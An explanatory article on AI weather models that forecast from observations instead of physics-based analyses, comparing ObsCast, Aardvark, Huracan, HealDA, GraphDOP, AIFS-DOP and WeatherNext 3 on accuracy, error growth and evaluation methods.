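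Forecasters also care about how much a forecast changes from one run to the next, which none of these scores measure. When Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September, Google's model had much smaller track errors than the official forecast, but its early tracks changed far more between runs. The National Hurricane Center deliberately changes its forecasts gradually, even when that makes them somewhat less accurate, because emergency managers may have to order evacuations based on them. Its forecasters also see Google's tracks before they issue their own, so the two forecasts aren't independent. Starting a new run every hour gives a forecast more chances to change, which matters to users who have to act on it, and nobody has yet published a test of how steady WeatherNext 3's hourly runs are.

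## Models that start from observations alone

Regional AI weather models have learned from observations for years, and since 2024 several global models have produced forecasts without starting from an analysis. Rasp and colleagues cite some of these models but probably don't count them as state of the art, since their abstract says that state-of-the-art AI weather models are "exclusively initialized with and trained on analysis data". That is nearly right for the leading global models, such as GraphCast and GenCast.

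A model can depend on analysis data for training as well as for starting each forecast. Several global models that start from observations alone were trained on the ERA5 reanalysis, so they can still pick up its biases.

### Regional models

Most early models that learned from observations did nowcasting, or forecasting rain and other local weather for the next few hours. They often covered a limited area, according to *GraphDOP* (2024), which describes one of the global models discussed below. Local observations are most useful at such short ranges.

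Earlier observation-based networks had been competitive with the best physics-based probability forecasts only for rain, and only up to 12 hours ahead. Google's MetNet-3, described in *Deep Learning for Day Forecasts from Sparse Observations* (2023), forecasts rain, wind, temperature and dewpoint up to 24 hours ahead, with detail down to 1 km and 2 minutes. It trains on scattered readings but learns to fill in the whole map, which is part of what data assimilation does. Google was already using MetNet-3's forecasts in Google Search in 2023, about three years before WeatherNext 3.

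In *Skillful high-resolution weather forecasting independent of physical models*, Zhao, Xiang and colleagues (2026) present ObsCast, a regional model that uses no output from a physics-based model in training or in forecasting. One of its two networks turns satellite images, radar and station readings into hourly maps on a 0.05° grid. To train it, Zhao and colleagues hid a station's reading and had the network reconstruct it from three hours of data in the surrounding 25 × 25 grid cells. The trained network can estimate conditions in cells with no station in the same way, so its maps cover all the land.

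The other network learns to forecast these maps up to 18 hours ahead, in three six-hour steps. It takes the last six hours of observations as input, including balloon and polar-orbiting satellite data from a wider area. Like WeatherNext 3, it also learns to predict satellite images.

Zhao and colleagues tested ObsCast over the United States on the first three days of each month in 2023. They compared it with HRRR (the US 3 km forecast), HRES and GFS (the US global forecast). At about 800 stations kept out of training, ObsCast had the lowest errors for temperature, dewpoint, humidity and wind at most lead times, though HRRR overtook it on temperature after about 14 hours. For rain, ObsCast was ahead for the first four to eight hours. A version for Europe also mostly beat HRES and GFS, but when checked against station readings, its lead on light rain lasted only about five hours.

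These results are good, but the baselines were raw forecasts. HRRR tends to forecast stronger winds than stations report, and a routine statistical correction would remove much of that error. ObsCast also depends on dense networks like the one in the US, where the number of stations reporting temperature rose from about 16,000 to 23,000 between 2018 and 2024. Its errors grew along the Canadian border, where weather enters from outside the forecast area. A global model has no such border, but it must estimate the upper air everywhere, including over oceans with few instruments.

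### Global models that build their own analysis

One way to forecast from observations alone is to train a network to turn them into an analysis, then feed that analysis to an AI forecast model. *Aardvark weather* (2024) describes the first system to go from raw observations to global forecasts without using output from a physics-based model at forecast time. Aardvark uses roughly a tenth as many observations as operational systems and works on a 1.41° grid, with cells about 155 km wide at the equator. Its developers reported lower errors than operational physics-based forecasts for several variables and lead times.

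*HealDA* (Gupta, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026) points out that Aardvark matches or beats HRES only at the longest lead times, when its maps are visibly blurred. Blurring lowers the average error because a sharp storm forecast in the wrong place adds error both where the model put it and where it really was. A blurred map avoids that double penalty but is less useful to someone who needs to know how strong the storm could be.

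A later version of Aardvark produces an ensemble, which allows a fairer comparison. According to *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026), the ensemble's average forecast has errors 11% lower than the original model's. But the ensemble's CRPS is worse than that of ENS, ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, at every lead time. The gap averages 71% after one day and narrows to 9–17% by day 10. It is largest for pressure and for the height of pressure surfaces. The model receives no aircraft or radio occultation data, both of which help operational systems estimate these quantities, and it makes little use of balloon data.

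*Huracan* (2025) describes another ensemble system, which runs on a 1° grid and starts from satellite radiation measurements and in situ readings. Its reported CRPS is as good as or better than that of ENS for most variables and lead times, but worse for pressure and height. Huracan gets these results with slightly older data than ENS, which also uses observations made after its official start time. Both of Huracan's networks were trained on ERA5, and its developers acknowledge that the system will learn some of ERA5's biases.

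Gupta and colleagues object that Huracan's developers scored each system against its own analysis, which favours the system with the blurrier analysis. Suppose two neighbouring towns have temperatures of 10 and 14 °C, and a blurred analysis shows 12 °C for both. A forecast of 12 °C for both towns would match that analysis exactly, even though it is 2 °C off in each town.

For temperature near the ground one day ahead, ENS has a CRPS of 0.41 °C when scored against ERA5 and 0.30 °C against its own analysis. Gupta and colleagues estimate that the choice of reference can shift scores by as much as a day of lead time. Huracan's results therefore don't establish that it matches ENS. ERA5 isn't a neutral reference either, because it favours networks trained to imitate it. Scoring Huracan and ENS against measurements from weather balloons and stations would be a better test.

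### What a worse starting point costs

Gupta and colleagues developed HealDA at NVIDIA, NOAA and the research organisation MITRE. It produces only the analysis, so they could pair it with existing forecast models and measure how errors in the starting state affect later forecast skill.

HealDA produces an analysis of 74 fields on a grid of about 1°. It uses about 10 million measurements from a 24-hour window that ends three hours after the time of the analysis. The measurements come from microwave satellite instruments, radio occultation, balloons, aircraft, buoys and satellite wind estimates. HealDA learned by reproducing ERA5. One analysis takes less than a second on a single GPU, while the set of analyses that ECMWF uses to start ENS takes about an hour on roughly 1,800 computer nodes.

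Gupta and colleagues approximate the growth of forecast errors as

$$\|\delta x_t\|\approx\|\delta x_0\|\,e^{(\lambda+\delta\lambda)t}.$$

Here $\delta x_0$ is the initial error and $\delta x_t$ is the error after time $t$. The rate $\lambda$ is the error growth due to the chaotic nature of weather, and $\delta\lambda$ is the extra growth caused by faults in the forecast model. Errors roughly double each day, so if one system's initial error is twice another's, its five-day forecast is only about as good as the other's six-day forecast, a loss of about 24 hours. If the initial error is 1.5 times as large, the loss is $\log_2 1.5 \approx 0.58$ days, or 14 hours.

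HealDA's error against ERA5 for the height of the 500 hPa pressure surface, about 5.5 km up, is around 5 metres, compared with around 2.5 metres for the HRES analysis. HealDA's errors for upper-level wind and temperature are 50–100% larger than HRES's, but near the ground the two are similar. The formula would therefore predict a loss of roughly 14 to 24 hours.

The measured loss was close to that. Gupta and colleagues ran three AI forecast models from HealDA and from ERA5. The forecasts started from HealDA lost up to 12–18 hours of lead time with FourCastNet 3, about 12 hours with Aurora, and 18–24 hours with FengWu. Errors grew at almost the same rate from both starting states, so the lost skill came from the starting state rather than from the forecast models handling unfamiliar input poorly.

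A comparison with ENS shows how the gap changes over time. These are the errors of each ensemble's average forecast for the 500 hPa height, converted to metres:

| | At the start | After 1 day | After 5 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealDA with FourCastNet 3 | 4.8 | 6.9 | 33 |
| ENS | 2.7 | 4.8 | 29 |

HealDA starts with about as much error as ENS has after one day. The relative gap then shrinks from 79% initially to 16% after five days, because errors grow more slowly once they are large. The simple formula doesn't account for this slowdown, which may also explain why systems such as Aardvark look most competitive at long lead times, when every forecast is poor.

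The comparison with HRES probably makes HealDA look somewhat worse than it is. ERA5 and the HRES analysis use many of the same observations and similar software, so they share some errors. Gupta and colleagues therefore also checked six-hour forecasts against direct measurements. The forecasts that started from HealDA were still slightly worse than those from ERA5 on every variable, most of all for wind at high altitude.

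Gupta and colleagues trace it to overfitting, especially in the largest weather patterns. Twenty years of training data contain only about 7,300 days, each with one global pattern, so a network that has to infer the whole pattern from scattered measurements has few examples to learn from. Forecasting six hours ahead is a more local problem, with far more examples. Weather systems move at up to about 50 metres per second, or roughly 1,000 km in six hours, so each region of that size provides a nearly separate training example.

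WeatherNext 3 avoids this problem by using ECMWF's estimate of the global pattern, so its network has to learn only the more local six-hour forecast. Another possible approach, giving HealDA a short forecast as a first guess, improved its analyses by only about 10% in early experiments.

HealDA learned to reproduce ERA5, so Gupta and colleagues expect the quality of ERA5 to cap its performance. To do better than physics-based analyses, a network would need another source of information.

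### Predicting observations from observations

ECMWF is trying to avoid that limit by training networks on the observations themselves, an approach it calls AI-DOP, for direct observation prediction. *Data driven weather forecasts trained and initialised directly from observations* (McNally, Lessig and colleagues, 2024) describes a network that learns to predict the observations of one period from those of the period before, without using analysis or reanalysis at any stage. By the following winter, *An update on AI–DOP* (McNally, Lessig and colleagues, 2025) reported the first skilful medium-range forecasts from observations alone.

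To predict what a satellite will measure tomorrow, the network has to represent the atmosphere internally and predict how it will change. Boucher, Alexe and colleagues explain in *AI-Direct Observation Prediction* (2026) that the network learns replacements for three parts of a conventional system: data assimilation, the forecast model and the observation operators. They have some evidence that it also learns real features of the instruments. A satellite instrument pointed at an angle measures through more air than one pointed straight down, which changes its readings towards the edges of the image. When the team set the viewing angle to zero everywhere, the network's predictions changed in a way that suggests it had learned this effect.

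GraphDOP is the first well-developed model of this kind. It takes in 12 hours of observations, links each one to the nearest point on a grid of about 1°, and advances its forecast three hours at a time. Although it trains only where instruments have taken measurements, it can predict any observed quantity at any place. It can therefore produce a global map of wind at 200 hPa, including areas with no wind observations.

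Boucher, Alexe and colleagues (2026), in *AI-DOP*, compared GraphDOP with ECMWF's physics-based forecasting system (IFS) at the same resolution, using in situ observations from June 2022. These are the results for the northern hemisphere outside the tropics:

| Variable | GraphDOP compared with IFS |
|---|---|
| 2-metre temperature | Error of 1.8 °C against 2.4 °C at the start; ahead until about day 4 |
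| 10-metre wind | Ahead out to day 10 |
| Upper-air temperature, wind and height | About level for 24–36 hours, then behind |

Boucher and colleagues attribute the surface results to the network learning directly from measurements near the ground. As with WeatherNext 3's gains at airports, part of the advantage probably comes from training on the kind of readings used for scoring. The comparison used a coarsened version of IFS and covered one summer month. GraphDOP's errors are higher in winter, when it may lack useful measurements, such as those of snow.

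GraphDOP's upper-air errors also grow faster than those of conventional forecasts. *DAWP* (2025) suggests that this kind of problem can arise because the network learns from scattered observations but produces complete maps, so later steps can involve data unlike the input it first learned from.

*Earth-o1* (2026) describes another global model built around observations. This model also performs well near the ground. Its errors equal those of IFS for the first 18 hours, and its wind error is about 8% lower than that of IFS from 18 to 96 hours.

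### ECMWF's real-time prototype

ECMWF's newer version, AIFS-DOP, first puts the observations onto a regular grid and marks the gaps as missing, then predicts gridded observations. Early tests suggested that this slows the growth of errors. Pinnington, Lean and colleagues described the model in 2026.

Rivera (2026), a former forecaster at Spain's weather agency, AEMET, summarises the AIFS-DOP results in *Predecir el tiempo directamente desde las observaciones*. The model trained on about 40 years of observations at a resolution of about 100 km. In the medium range, it was competitive with IFS on several surface and upper-air measures, especially in the tropics. The test covered one year of forecasts from 2021 and 2022 and used the IFS of that time. ECMWF has since upgraded IFS, and the best AI models that start from ECMWF analyses are more accurate still, so this result doesn't show that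 AIFS-DOP matches the current leaders.

By November 2026 the model was running every day on live data. ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) describes a prototype with two versions, at about 100 km and 30 km. Both use the last 30 hours of observations, divided into five six-hour windows. These observations include microwave and infrared satellite measurements, radio occultation, and data from balloons, aircraft, ships and stations. Forecasts are ready within minutes of the latest observations arriving, much sooner than with WeatherNext 3. New data arrive every ten minutes, so ECMWF could in principle run the model every hour or half-hour.

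The prototype captured the structure and winds of storm Boelo (24–25 October) three days ahead. Rivera points out that a forecast of one storm can't replace a systematic test.

Live data also showed that a model that doesn't use an analysis still needs a way to reject bad measurements. Some buoys reported pressures that were far too low, and the model produced small storms that didn't exist. The team fixed this by comparing new readings with an earlier AI-DOP forecast and rejecting those that were too far off, much as conventional data assimilation does.

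ECMWF has also used AIFS-DOP to reconstruct past weather, which tests how complete a picture it can build. ECMWF's *Machine learning opens new opportunities for global reanalysis* reports that the model produced maps for every six hours from 1981 to 2022 in one working day. When ECMWF checked them against observations that neither AIFS-DOP nor ERA5 had used, the upper-level wind errors were close to ERA5's at the same resolution. For some surface variables, the errors fell between those of ERA5 and its predecessor, ERA-Interim. But the reconstruction made the air too humid in very dry regions, and small-scale motion and hurricanes too weak, partly because of the 112 km grid.

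The main models differ in what they read and what they learned to predict:

| Model | Grid spacing | Main starting data | Training target | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ObsCast | 5.5 km, regional | Stations, radar, satellites, balloons | Station readings, then its own hourly maps | Research |
| Aardvark | 155 km | Satellites and in situ readings | ERA5 | Research |
| Huracan | 110 km | Satellites and in situ readings | ERA5 | Research |
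| HealDA | 100 km | Satellites and in situ readings | ERA5 | Research; analysis only |
| GraphDOP | 100 km internally | Satellites and in situ readings | Future observations | Experimental |
| AIFS-DOP | 100 km and 30 km | Satellites and in situ readings | Future observations | Experimental, runs daily |
| WeatherNext 3 | 28 km, surface fields 11 km | ECMWF analysis or short forecast, satellite images | Analysis data and observations | Operational |

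### The case for keeping physics-based analysis

For the upper air, physics-based analysis is still the most accurate starting point that researchers have demonstrated. Forecasts that start from HealDA's less accurate analysis lose most of a day of skill. Physics-based analysis should also cope better with missing data, because its first guess carries earlier information forward. When microwave satellite data dropped out for long periods in 2022, HealDA's errors rose by about 5–10% for most variables and by more for pressure heights.

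An analysis has many uses beyond starting ECMWF's own forecasts. Modigliani and colleagues explain that ECMWF's member states can use it to start their own regional forecasts, and say it needs to be "global, timely and physically consistent". An AI forecast model can predict well from an internal state that doesn't provide the temperatures, winds and pressures a national weather service needs.

Physics-based models also contain knowledge that routine observations may not provide. Their developers have used measurements from field campaigns, in which researchers study a process such as cloud formation in detail for a few weeks. ECMWF researchers note that AI-DOP was not trained on these data. They have raised the possibility of doing so, but it isn't clear whether a network could learn a rule that holds worldwide from a short campaign in one place.

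The drawbacks of data assimilation are the computing it requires and the delay it adds. It accounts for about 40% of the computing in ECMWF's operational breakdown, according to figures that Gupta and colleagues cite.

### The case for a hybrid

A hybrid model keeps the analysis's accurate starting state and adds observations where the analysis is weak or out of date. Results from observation-only models support combining the two in this way. ObsCast and GraphDOP do best near the ground, where stations measure the weather directly, but GraphDOP falls behind in the upper air after about a day. WeatherNext 3 takes its upper-air starting state from ECMWF and learns local temperature and rain from observations or estimates based on them.

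In slides from April 2025, ECMWF staff described combinations of AIFS and observations as "already showing promise" and presented them as a fallback if AI-DOP didn't work as well as they hoped.

A hybrid model can't run for long without the physics-based system, and it inherits that system's errors and has to wait for its output. The images WeatherNext 3 uses may correct some of those errors, but by how much is unknown. The model also doesn't receive balloon, aircraft or microwave satellite data directly, although these are important for estimating the upper air. Google could add them without giving up the analysis.

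### The case for observations alone

The best argument for learning from observations alone is that a better starting state may improve forecasts more than a better forecast model would. Boucher and colleagues cite an estimate by the meteorologist George Craig that a better model could extend useful forecasts by one or two days, and a better starting state by four or five. An AI model that starts from a physics-based analysis mainly improves on the forecast model, while one that learns directly from observations might also improve the starting state.

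ERA5 assimilates less than 5% of the available observations, according to Boucher and colleagues. Some of the unused data would add little information, because neighbouring satellite measurements often repeat each other. But the unused data also include cloudy scenes and instruments that conventional systems can't easily handle, and a network may be able to learn from them.

No observation-only global model has yet shown upper-air forecasts as good as those of the best models that start from an analysis. Such a model also has to keep working when satellites fail or are replaced, and Rivera reports that losing large groups of observations can make AI-DOP's forecasts worse. Realistic-looking maps aren't enough to show that a model works, so Rivera wants tests of whether the winds, pressures and temperatures change together as physics requires, especially in extreme weather.

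ECMWF is therefore developing both approaches. Its operational AI model still depends on 4D-Var, and it expects ERA5 and ERA6 to remain the main training data for leading AI models. It also expects AI to get more value from satellite observations, and Boucher and colleagues describe a forecasting system based only on observations as an ambition whose final design is undecided. AIFS-DOP now runs daily, so ECMWF could compare it directly with WeatherNext 3 and its own forecasts, scoring each from the time it becomes available against later balloon and aircraft measurements. AIFS-DOP would probably start with larger upper-air errors, but its forecasts would be several hours fresher.
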